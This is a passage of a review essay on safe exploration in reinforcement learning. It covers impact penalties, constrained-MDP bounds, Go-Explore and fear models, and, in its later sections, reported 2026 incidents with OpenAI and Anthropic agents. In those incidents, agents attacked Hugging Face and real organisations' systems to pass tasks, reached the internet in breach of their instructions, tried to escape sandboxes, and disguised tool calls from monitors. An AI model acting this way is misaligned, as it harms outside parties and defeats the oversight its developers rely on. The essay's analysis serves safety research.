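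penalty = m·(1 − 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2))))

The penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton, 1 for 2 newtons, and almost 5 for 5 newtons. The task was to press a block with more than 5 newtons, for a reward of 1. An agent that jabs the block loses far more than it gains, whereas one that builds up the force in steps of about 1 newton is penalized only about 0.6.

So a gentle press earns a net reward, but agents trained with the task reward and the penalty never discovered this. They received the penalty long before they earned the reward, and learned to touch nothing. The agents on the invisible path got stuck in the same way.

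Curiosity alone had the opposite effect. When the agent received a bonus for surprising movements, with no penalty and no task, its hardest impact in each run was usually between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty reduced this to between 0 and 5 newtons. But the agent then earned the bonus mostly by putting the hand into unusual positions, and it failed the pressing task when the researchers gave it that task.

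Making the agent curious about the penalty itself worked. A second model predicted how large the penalty would be, and the agent earned a bonus when the prediction was wrong. The bonus applied only when the agent had made some impact, and it shrank towards zero as the penalty grew. The agent therefore had a reason to explore light contact, and it needed to know only that hard contact was bad, not exactly how bad.

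With this bonus, agents learned the task as quickly as agents that had no penalty, and did it gently. The researchers then made the block fragile, so that it broke at any impact above 3 newtons. Agents with only the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Those with the penalty and the new bonus learned fastest. Tests on a real hand, with three runs for each method, agreed with the simulations.

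This is the clearest case of a changed drive making an agent both safer and better at learning. It depends on light contact being harmless while still showing something about the effects of heavy contact. A robot can learn something about what 5 newtons would do to a block by touching it with 1, but it has no similarly mild way to test a fall from a ledge. The agent also learned by making mistakes, and an impact of 5 newtons, the hardest it reached while exploring, would have broken the fragile block.

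### Turning the bonus down

The last proposal leaves the bonus unchanged but adjusts its weight. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that novelty bonuses help in some games and distract the agent in others. Its method, EIPO, requires the curious policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus. Nobody knows that best policy beforehand, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the two.

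The agent maximises

r = (1 + α)·rᵉ + rⁱ

and the program adjusts α as it learns. If the curious policy earns less task reward than the other one, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, α falls. With α = 1 the task reward counts twice as much as the bonus, and with α = 9 ten times as much.

In one test, the task reward was at the top of a map, and objects along the bottom changed place in every episode, so they were always novel. An agent with an ordinary bonus pursued the objects. With EIPO, α fell at first, so the agent explored more, and α rose after the agent had found the task reward.

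Chen and colleagues then tested agents on 61 Atari games. The probability that an agent with random network distillation beat one trained on the task reward alone was 0.49, no better than chance. With EIPO, it was 0.65. EIPO did about as well as the ordinary bonus in the games where the bonus was useful.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) has a related aim but builds the protection into the bonus. It extends potential-based shaping, an older technique that rewards the agent for moving to a higher-rated state and, apart from discounting, takes away the same amount when it moves back, so the agent earns nothing by repeating a loop. The extended version also accounts for what the agent has learned, and it leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. The researchers used it to convert a prediction-error bonus so that the agent no longer kept watching a noisy television. Designers have to convert each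 bonus by hand.

Either method would help the robot on the ledge if falls reduced its task reward, because 79 visits for novelty would no longer be worthwhile. But both methods protect only the task reward. If the robot damages something that its task reward doesn't cover, the curious policy still scores as well as the other one, so the damage doesn't raise α.

EIPO's requirement also takes effect too late for safety. In a task with sparse rewards, neither policy earns anything until the agent first finds the reward, so the requirement is met whatever the agent does. It begins to restrain the bonus only after the agent has explored enough to succeed, and by then the agent has already visited most of the dangerous places.

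## What limits on risk cost in knowledge

How much knowledge an agent gives up by staying safe depends on the kind of limit it has to obey. Huang and colleagues prove that SWEET, their curious agent, can keep within its cost budget and still learn enough about every policy, with almost no extra data. The agent in the row of nine cells, however, never learned anything about the three safe cells beyond the ditch, and more time wouldn't have helped. The results differ because SWEET only has to keep its expected cost low, so it may occasionally run a dangerous policy. The agent in the row must never enter a cell that might be unsafe, so it can't cross the ditch.

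### A budget and a ban

Suppose we apply both limits to the same row. Crossing the ditch has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the agent starts every episode in the first cell. With a budget of 0.01 per episode, the agent may cross in 1% of episodes, chosen at random. Over 10,000 episodes, that gives about 100 crossings, enough to estimate any probability on the far side with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If the ditch is banned, the agent never crosses, no matter how many episodes it runs.

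Now let a cost of 1 stand for a catastrophe, such as the loss of the machine. The same budget permits 100 expected catastrophes in 10,000 episodes, which an owner with plenty of cheap machines might accept. But if the first catastrophe is final, an agent that uses its whole budget has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 episodes, the same as the delivery robot's chance of surviving 100 trips. Its chance of surviving 10,000 episodes is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The agent learns from mixing a dangerous policy with a safe one only if it can continue after a bad episode.

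Where a catastrophe is final, it makes more sense to limit the risk over the agent's whole life. Say the owner wants at least a 90 per cent chance that the agent survives everything it tries. If each trial of some action is fatal with probability p, the agent can make at most

n = ln 0.9 / ln(1 − p)

trials. That is one trial if p is 10 per cent, 10 trials if it is 1 per cent and 105 if it is 0.1 per cent. Ten trials don't teach much, since they leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. If the owner insists on a 99 per cent chance of survival, the agent gets a single trial at a risk of 1 per cent and none at 10 per cent. A ban is the extreme case, where the owner accepts no risk and the agent gets no trials.

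Trials are an especially poor way to learn about the fatal risk itself. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, an agent needs about 3,000 trials without an accident. If the risk is in fact 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of surviving that many. Surviving the trials gives 95 per cent confidence only because a risk that high would have had a 95 per cent chance of killing the agent.

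### The price of a thin margin

Even where the agent can recover from every accident, learning takes many samples if the safest way of acting is already close to the limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) work out how many in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. Relaxed feasibility lets the policy that the agent ends up with break the constraint by a small amount ε, while strict feasibility doesn't let it break the constraint at all. In both cases, the policy's reward has to be within ε of the best that the constraint allows.

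Their agent learns from a simulator that returns a possible next state for any state and action the agent chooses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that has no simulator and learns by acting in its environment. The table shows how much data is enough in each case, again without constants or logarithms.

| | Simulator (queries) | Real interaction (episodes) |
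|---|---|---|
| No constraint | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SAH³/ε² |
| Relaxed feasibility | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SAH³/ε² |
| Strict feasibility | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

S, A and H mean the same as in SWEET's bounds. γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent's objective covers. ζ, like SWEET's Δ, is how far the safest possible policy stays below the limit.

A constraint that the final policy may break slightly therefore adds nothing to the dominant term. For a strict constraint, both columns give an extra factor of 1/z², where z is the margin as a share of the largest possible total cost. If the margin is a hundredth of that total, the agent needs 10,000 times as much data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) contains a bound with the same factor, written there as 1/ζ², for agents that run without episodes.

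SWEET's upper bound includes a similar factor, which a better algorithm might avoid. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a factor under strict feasibility, at least on the hardest problems. Their proof covers agents with a simulator, but Liu and colleagues point out that the result must also hold for agents without one, because a simulator can be used to run an agent that learns by acting.

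A small example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the cost budget is 0.10 and the agent has two policies. The cautious policy earns no reward, and the adventurous one earns a reward of 1 but has a cost 0.20 higher. The agent's cost estimates may be off by 0.005, so it aims for a cost of 0.095 to be sure of staying within the budget.

If the cautious policy has a cost of zero, the margin is 0.10. The agent could run the adventurous policy half the time, and aiming low reduces that to 47.5 per cent, so it loses a twentieth of its reward. If the cautious policy has a cost of 0.09, the margin is only 0.01, and the agent could run the adventurous policy 5 per cent of the time. Aiming low reduces that to 2.5 per cent, so it loses half. To bring the loss back to a twentieth, the agent has to estimate costs ten times more accurately. The error shrinks with the square root of the amount of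 data, so this takes 100 times as much data.

This margin belongs to the safest policy that exists, which the agent may not know. The margin of the baseline policy, the one the agent starts with, matters in a different way. For finitely many states and a later task with no constraint, the full bound for SWEET is

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the safest policy's margin and κ the baseline's. The second term doesn't grow as the agent aims for greater accuracy. It presumably reflects the start of learning, when the agent may run only the baseline. With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.04, the second term adds about 6 per cent to the total. With κ = 0.001, it makes the total 101 times as large as the first term alone. An owner who can find a slightly more cautious baseline may save the agent a great deal of time.

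The "strict" requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to the final policy. The agent with a simulator can't hurt anyone while it learns, but the agent that learns by acting can. Liu and colleagues count that agent's violations leniently, letting an episode under budget cancel one that was over by the same amount. Their agent also subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of anything it has seldom tried, so unfamiliar actions look safer than the data suggest. This optimism gives the agent a reason to try such actions and learn how unsafe they are, and a slightly tightened budget makes up for the error in the strict case. The low data requirement in the last column therefore depends partly on letting the agent exceed its budget while it learns, which SWEET isn't allowed to do.

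The same formulas apply to forbidding a state, which is equivalent to giving it a cost and setting the budget to zero. Cost can't be negative, so even the safest policy has no margin below the budget, and the strict bound on the amount of data becomes infinite. SWEET's theorem excludes this case because no baseline can cost less than zero.

### Dying in a simulator

An agent can still learn about a place it isn't allowed to visit if it gets the information from another source, usually a simulator, where an accident wastes only computing time. SOOPER, for example, does most of its curiosity-driven exploration in a model of its environment.

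Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Go-Explore* that agents with exploration bonuses fail at hard games partly because they use up the bonuses. For example, an agent might explore half of a maze to the west, then drift into another maze to the east and explore all of it. By then it has already collected the bonuses along the path back to the unexplored half and has probably forgotten the way, so nothing draws it back.

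Their algorithm keeps an archive instead. It shrinks each picture on the screen to 11 by 8 grey squares and treats pictures that then look the same as one place. For each place, it saves how it got there and the complete state of the game. It then repeats a simple cycle:

1. It picks a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
2. It restores the saved game, which puts it back in that place immediately.
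3. It takes random actions for up to 100 frames.
4. It adds any new place to the archive, and replaces the saved route to an old one if the new route is shorter or scores more.

If the player dies, the algorithm ignores the last action and picks another place. It doesn't need to learn to avoid dying, because it can always restart from a moment before the mistake. Restoring saved games also cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold, compared with replaying the route each time.

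After this phase, a neural network learned to play from the best routes, in a version of the game with some randomness. It averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier agents with exploration bonuses. With some knowledge of the game built into the archive, the average was 666,474. On *Pitfall!*, earlier agents had never scored above zero without human demonstrations. The game gives many small penalties and few rewards, and ordinary agents learned to stand still or pace near the start. Go-Explore averaged 59,494, again with some built-in knowledge.

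The same problem would affect a robot that looks for survivors after a disaster. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that if its designer also penalises it for getting damaged, it may learn not to explore, because at first it is much more likely to get damaged than to find anyone. In a simulator, the designer can leave that penalty out until the robot has found its way around.

But the agent then learns about the simulator, which differs somewhat from the real world. Of 100 runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of these the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues had to remove these routes before training the network. A thorough explorer is good at finding such bugs, and a robot trained this way might learn a trick that fails or does harm outside the simulator.

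Simulators are least reliable about whatever their builders didn't know. A rover simulator, for example, needs a value for the strength of the soil's crust. If the builders guessed that value, the rover can learn only their guess, however many times it drives over the simulated crust.

### Learned models and old records

A learned world model avoids some of this guessing because the agent fits it to what it has observed. The agent can use the model to fill gaps between observations and combine them into plans it has never carried out. The model is least reliable far from its data, where the forbidden places are, and the agent can't always use it to identify those places. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that judging whether an action is reversible presupposes a model that already contains the relevant options and consequences. In realistic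 cases, there is no correct model to check it against. If the model leaves out the possibility of the crust breaking, the agent will compute a route home from the middle of it and conclude that the trip is reversible.

Records from other machines can include situations that the agent is not allowed to explore, and accidents that a careful agent would avoid and so never record itself. But rare accidents are often missing from these records. If a route is fatal once in 10,000 trips, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a record of 1,000 trips includes no fatal accidents.

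Records of past choices also reflect the judgement of whoever made them. Suppose earlier operators drove over dark soil 1,000 times without getting stuck, but only where a radar survey had found firm ground underneath. If nobody recorded the surveys, dark soil will look safe everywhere.

### Networks that forgot the danger

An agent that learns from its own accidents may also forget them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, dating back to 2016) studied DQN, an early algorithm in which a neural network learns the value of each action. The network can forget what it has learned about one state because each update for another state also changes its output for the first. An agent that stores what it learns about each state in a table does not have this problem.

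The better an agent gets at avoiding catastrophes, the fewer it has to learn from. Suppose it has 100 accidents early in training and none afterwards. If it keeps only its last million steps in memory, the accidents disappear from its training data within another million steps. If it keeps every step and samples them uniformly, then after 10 million steps only one example in 100,000 shows an accident, so training on batches of 32 would include one about once in 3,000 updates. In either case, the policy can drift back towards the danger.

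Lipton and colleagues show this with a game called *Adventure Seeker*. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by about 0.01 at each step, and earns a reward equal to the position. The player falls off if it goes past either end. A good policy is to climb when low and step back when close to the top. The DQN agent quickly learned this and stopped falling, but with more training it came to move right from every position and fell again. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it settled into a constant rate of failures.

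Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, with a memory of its own. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model learns to tell them apart from equal numbers of each, so danger makes up half of its training data however rare it has become. When the agent updates its estimate of an action, it aims for

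y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the next action, F(s′) is the fear model's estimate of the probability that the next state soon leads to a catastrophe, and λ sets how much this counts. The last term lowers the value of moving to states like those that came before an accident.

On *Adventure Seeker*, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the result depended on how early the warning came. A warning five steps before a failure was often too late to prevent it, so the researchers used 20 steps. Training the original network on its catastrophes more often didn't help.

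The Atari results were mixed. In *Asteroids*, the agent with a fear model earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the ordinary agent. In *Seaquest*, it earned more but lost lives at about the same rate, perhaps because it found a way to gain points by losing lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, it learned quickly, while the ordinary agent never scored within the time limit.

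Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time near danger, an accurate fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. This guarantee is of little use if the only way to the goal is along a narrow bridge, because ε may then be close to 1. The fear model also needs examples of catastrophes before it can predict them. If the agent cannot survive the first one, a designer would have to fill the danger buffer from another source, such as the accident records of other machines.

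These experiments show that an agent can forget a danger, but they don't measure how often newer agents do. The networks for the two simple tasks had a single hidden layer of 128 units. Forgetting was also the likely cause of the lapses that Saunders and colleagues saw in *Pong*. Any network that keeps training mainly on its own recent experience could forget for the same reason. Some common algorithms, including PPO, discard old experience after each round of updates, so they seem at least as prone to forgetting. An agent that stops learning once it is in use avoids this problem but can't learn anything new.

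### What people can tell an agent

An agent can learn from people's demonstrations and writing about places that neither it nor its mentor will ever go. Demonstrations mostly show what works, since a careful driver never shows what lies at the bottom of a ravine, but text can describe the ravine too. For example, a one-sentence warning on a bottle of cleaning product can save an agent from repeating a dangerous experiment.

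Text is least reliable where people have been wrong or haven't looked. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system trained to imitate human writing learns what people would say, which isn't always true because people disagree, make mistakes and sometimes lie. If every guidebook repeats the false claim that a crust is solid, a system that predicts guidebooks well will repeat it too. The system needs to treat each sentence as something a person wrote, and work out what would explain their writing it.

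### Understanding without acting

Bengio and colleagues build their proposal on this distinction. Their system, Scientist AI, would try to understand the world without acting in it. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would get no reward for what happens after it answers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term plan as training both parts from scratch to approximate Bayesian beliefs, with several weighted theories instead of a single best guess.

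If this worked, much of the conflict between curiosity and safety would disappear, because the part that learns would never take dangerous actions itself. Before another agent took a step, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the step if this was above a limit that people had set. It could also propose experiments, which Bengio and colleagues say makes reinforcement learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. To reduce the risk that the system influences the world through its answers, they suggest asking it what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on anything.

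The objection is that some facts can't be learned by watching. Take the record of 1,000 safe trips over dark soil, and suppose Scientist AI suspects the unrecorded surveys. On one theory, dark soil is always firm. On another, it gives way half the time, except where a survey has found firm ground. Both theories predict the record perfectly, so a longer record of the same kind can't help to choose between them. If they seemed equally likely at the start, they still do, and the chance that a rover will sink on unsurveyed dark soil is

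1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25

A sensible limit would block the trip. That is safe, but if the soil is firm, nobody finds out. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to become more accurate with more computing power, because it gets closer to the single best solution of its training problem. Here the best solution would still give 25 per cent, because more computing power can't supply an observation that nobody has made.

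*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would prove its designs safe, subject to checks by other methods, but it accepts that any such proof depends on a model of the world. A proof that the rover won't sink can be no more reliable than the model's information about soil.

None of this defeats the proposal, since Bengio and colleagues want their system to design experiments for people to carry out. But the choice of experiment still matters a great deal, because somebody or something has to carry it out. Driving the rover onto the dark soil has an expected information gain of about 0.22 nats. Dropping a weight as heavy as the rover onto the same soil, from an arm that can reach it, has the same expected gain if the soil responds to both in the same way. A system that ranked experiments only by what they teach would rank the two equally. To rank the weight higher, it also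 has to count what each experiment could destroy. For some questions, such as how a new drug affects people, there may be no safer substitute experiment.

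## Whether the assumptions hold outside controlled environments

Guarantees of safe learning depend on four things: a way to measure harm, a safe way of acting from the start, a sound estimate of the agent's uncertainty, and a reset after each episode. A robot in a simulator can have all four, but an agent built on a language model may have none. It sends commands to software tools that edit files, search databases or send emails. Nobody can list every way those commands might do harm, and sending an email or deleting a file may be impossible to undo.

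### Exploration bonuses for language models

Rewards are sparse when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through problems. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that models typically earn a reward only for a correct final answer. It lists novelty and curiosity rewards among the remedies researchers have adapted from older work.

Visit counts are of little use, because a model hardly ever writes the same long answer twice. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also points out that prediction-error bonuses and random network distillation need extra networks, which are awkward to add to a large model. It turns instead to the elliptical bonus, which usually has the form

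rⁱ = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the answer, taken from the model's internal activity, and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over earlier answers. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that few earlier answers shared. If φ recorded only which item on a fixed list the answer was, the formula would reduce to the familiar 1/√N.

*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that it finds surprising itself. The surprise B is the average of −ln p over the words of the answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. The bonus is

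rⁱ = min(α·B, |r|/κ)

where r is the task reward, α a scaling factor and κ sets the cap. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, each of its words had probability 1/2, α is 0.5 and κ is 4. The surprise is 0.69, which would give a bonus of 0.35, but the cap reduces it to 0.25. If a wrong answer is worth 0, it earns no bonus however strange it is.

When the bonus is added also matters. A common training method, GRPO, generates several answers to one question and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If all four answers in a group are wrong and earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, the last one scores 1.73, the same as a single correct answer among four would score without bonuses. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) avoids this by adding the bonus after that calculation, so a small bonus isn't scaled up.

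None of these formulas has a term for harm. The cap in *CDE* protects the task reward, as EIPO did for agents playing Atari games, so the bonus would not shrink if the agent caused damage that the task reward leaves out. This hardly matters while the model is only writing answers for a grader. The experiment described earlier, in which language-model agents lost reward for seeing the same thing twice, did count violations, but these were only invalid moves. None of this is evidence about how a curious agent would behave if it had an email account.

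### Seeking information without a bonus

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This judgement is provisional because the investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

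An agent with a novelty bonus is rewarded for reaching any unfamiliar place, useful or not, while an agent with only a task reward values information for its use in the task, as the Bayes-optimal agent did. Neither METR, in its main findings, nor Anthropic, in explaining its own incidents, names an exploration bonus as a cause. The origin of the behaviour in training is still an open question, and according to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace such behaviour to particular training runs.

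Anthropic described four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, the instructions for a hacking exercise stated that Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. The models got into real organisations' systems, and one of them published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real and a willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task.

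Training also partly explains it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that tasks which a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. To test this, the company trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the models trained without those environments misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment varied the reward for cheating, so it doesn't show what a novelty bonus would have added. But according to the same post, hacking evaluations favour persistence and creativity in probing the surroundings. A task reward alone can therefore produce a good deal of exploration.

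### A cost that the agent can influence

SWEET and ActSafe assume that the agent knows the cost function, but for an agent with software tools, people often write that function after the harm has occurred. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and then used the failures to build new tests.

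In practice, a monitor takes the place of the cost function. It is a second program that checks the agent's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

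A simulator registers a collision whatever the agent writes about it, but what an agent writes can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its incidents, the live ones that block actions reliably caught the behaviour. One that reads the reasoning afterwards would have missed the harmful package because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. In OpenAI's case, METR found that agents had successfully disguised tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

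Training rewards whatever keeps measured harm low, so an agent may gradually shift towards the harms that its monitor misses, as the *Road Runner* agent did when it found the positions its Blocker misjudged. If the monitor always missed one harm in five, a designer could compensate by lowering the limit on measured harm by a fifth, but that correction would be too small if the missed share grew during training. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

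### Undoing an action

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides a language-model agent's state into its context, the text it is working from, and the changes it has made in the world. The context can always be reset by deleting the latest part of it. Whether the agent's effects on the world can be reversed depends on the action. Some actions change nothing, some have an exact inverse, and others have no remedy or only an impractical one.

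Snapshots can make more actions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of a file or database before the agent overwrites or deletes it. This works only for things the system controls. For emails, published messages and requests to other companies' services, the paper recommends human approval before the agent acts.

Other work tries to predict whether an agent could undo a given action. *POLAR* (2026) gives each tool call a score between 0 and 1, based on labels that describe how the tools relate to one another:

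| What the labels establish | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action | w |
| Another tool makes up for it, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action is reversible only within a limit | w inside the limit, otherwise 0 |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has effects outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the label's weight. If w is 0.9 and a refund makes up for a purchase but leaves a loss of 0.2, the purchase scores 0.72. The method also searches for a way back from a whole sequence of actions, which is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent be able to return. For comparison, *POLAR* includes a simpler approach that shows a language model the tool call and asks it to answer "reversible" or "irreversible".

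*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) provides the largest set of labels, sorting 536 tools into five levels of reversibility. A tool's level can depend on how the agent uses it, and the default is conservative. Waghmare and Sufi applied a guard based on these levels to 2,158 recorded runs. In the 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the guard always stopped that action for approval. A rule that only separated reading from writing caught 18 of the 29. The guard added nine requests for approval over 1,209 harmless runs, so it would hardly tire the person answering them. Because the sample contains only 29 attacks, though, the guard could still miss up to about 10 per cent of such attacks.

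The labels themselves are less certain. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the draft labels with the tools' own descriptions for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 of them. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of those ratings matched. In tests with files, databases and web browsers, recovery also depended on what the system had saved and what had changed since, so a reversible deletion may become irreversible once other people have built on the new version.

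A curious agent makes labelling harder, because an exploration bonus would draw it towards the tools it has used least, and those may well be the ones nobody has labelled carefully. Looking something up isn't always harmless either. A query to an outside service sends out information that the agent can't take back, yet it would be put in the safest class because it seems to change nothing.

### Stopping as a safe baseline

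The obvious safe baseline for a software agent is to stop and report that it can't do the task. This takes little effort and needs no training data, but the agent must have a way to stop. In at least one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of a Claude model was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks without a safe exit in its analysis of the July attack. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable before they start.

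Stopping isn't safe in every state, either. SOOPER's guarantee requires the prior policy to have a limited expected cost from every state. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may do more damage than one that finishes.

Developers could use an existing model as the baseline if they know how it behaves. In Anthropic's simulation of the harmful-package incident, the original model, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models are clearly better, but SWEET needs a baseline with a known margin below its budget, and a 30 per cent failure rate leaves no margin under any budget an owner would accept. Anthropic is also unsure how far the figures apply outside the simulation.

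### Judging whether the world is real

ActSafe's proofs assume that the true values lie within the agent's error bars. The Anthropic incidents depended on a simpler question, whether the systems Claude could reach were real, and the models' estimates of this were badly wrong.

Suppose the instructions leave an agent 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. It then sees three independent signs of the real internet, each ten times as likely there as in a simulation. The odds that it is on the real internet rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, so a well-calibrated agent would now be 91 per cent sure that it is. An agent that treats each sign as only twice as likely on the real internet ends up 7 per cent sure and carries on as before.

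Anthropic's tests suggest something like the second case. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Another model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. An information-gain bonus would not have helped much, since the models already had the evidence and interpreted it badly.

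Better calibration alone might not have been enough either. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent that judged actions pessimistically would have needed far less evidence, because even a 1 per cent chance that the targets were real would have ruled out attacking them.

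A third model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. Most methods for safe exploration don't account for this kind of uncertainty, because they treat permissions as known and only the world as unknown.

### Limits on exploration during training

Developers responded by restricting where their models may explore during training. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pause was to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which models train. Most of the training had resumed by the announcement, but some environments still awaited human review. During an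 earlier freeze in April, Anthropic had flagged over 10 per cent of its environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says this documentation would ideally meet the standard of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Asking for one before training continues applies the idea to safe exploration, where harm may come before there is a finished system to deploy. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational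 north star" and accepts that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation. Its guidelines include monitors that can automatically pause a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

An incident on 20 September had shown why the pause needs testing too. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool found nothing useful, it got limited internet access through a faulty network setting and asked a public chatbot questions. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to cancel the run. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. By November it had a control that can cut off a model's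 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the strictest limit, an October move to training without the live internet. Models now train in what OpenAI calls an offline world, made of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that they keep their browsers and other tools there. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models.

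This approach bans access to the live internet and substitutes a simulator. A model can learn to search and read from stored pages, but, as is usual with simulators, it learns much less about how people and live services react to what it does. OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation. That may well be right for the skills it tests, but it means the model first uses the live internet after training.

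InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The industry could raise these limits as confidence in safety methods grows, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each threshold. This proposal goes further than the other measures, which restrict where a model explores, because it would directly cap the model's abilities. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

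### Whether a sandbox can be closed

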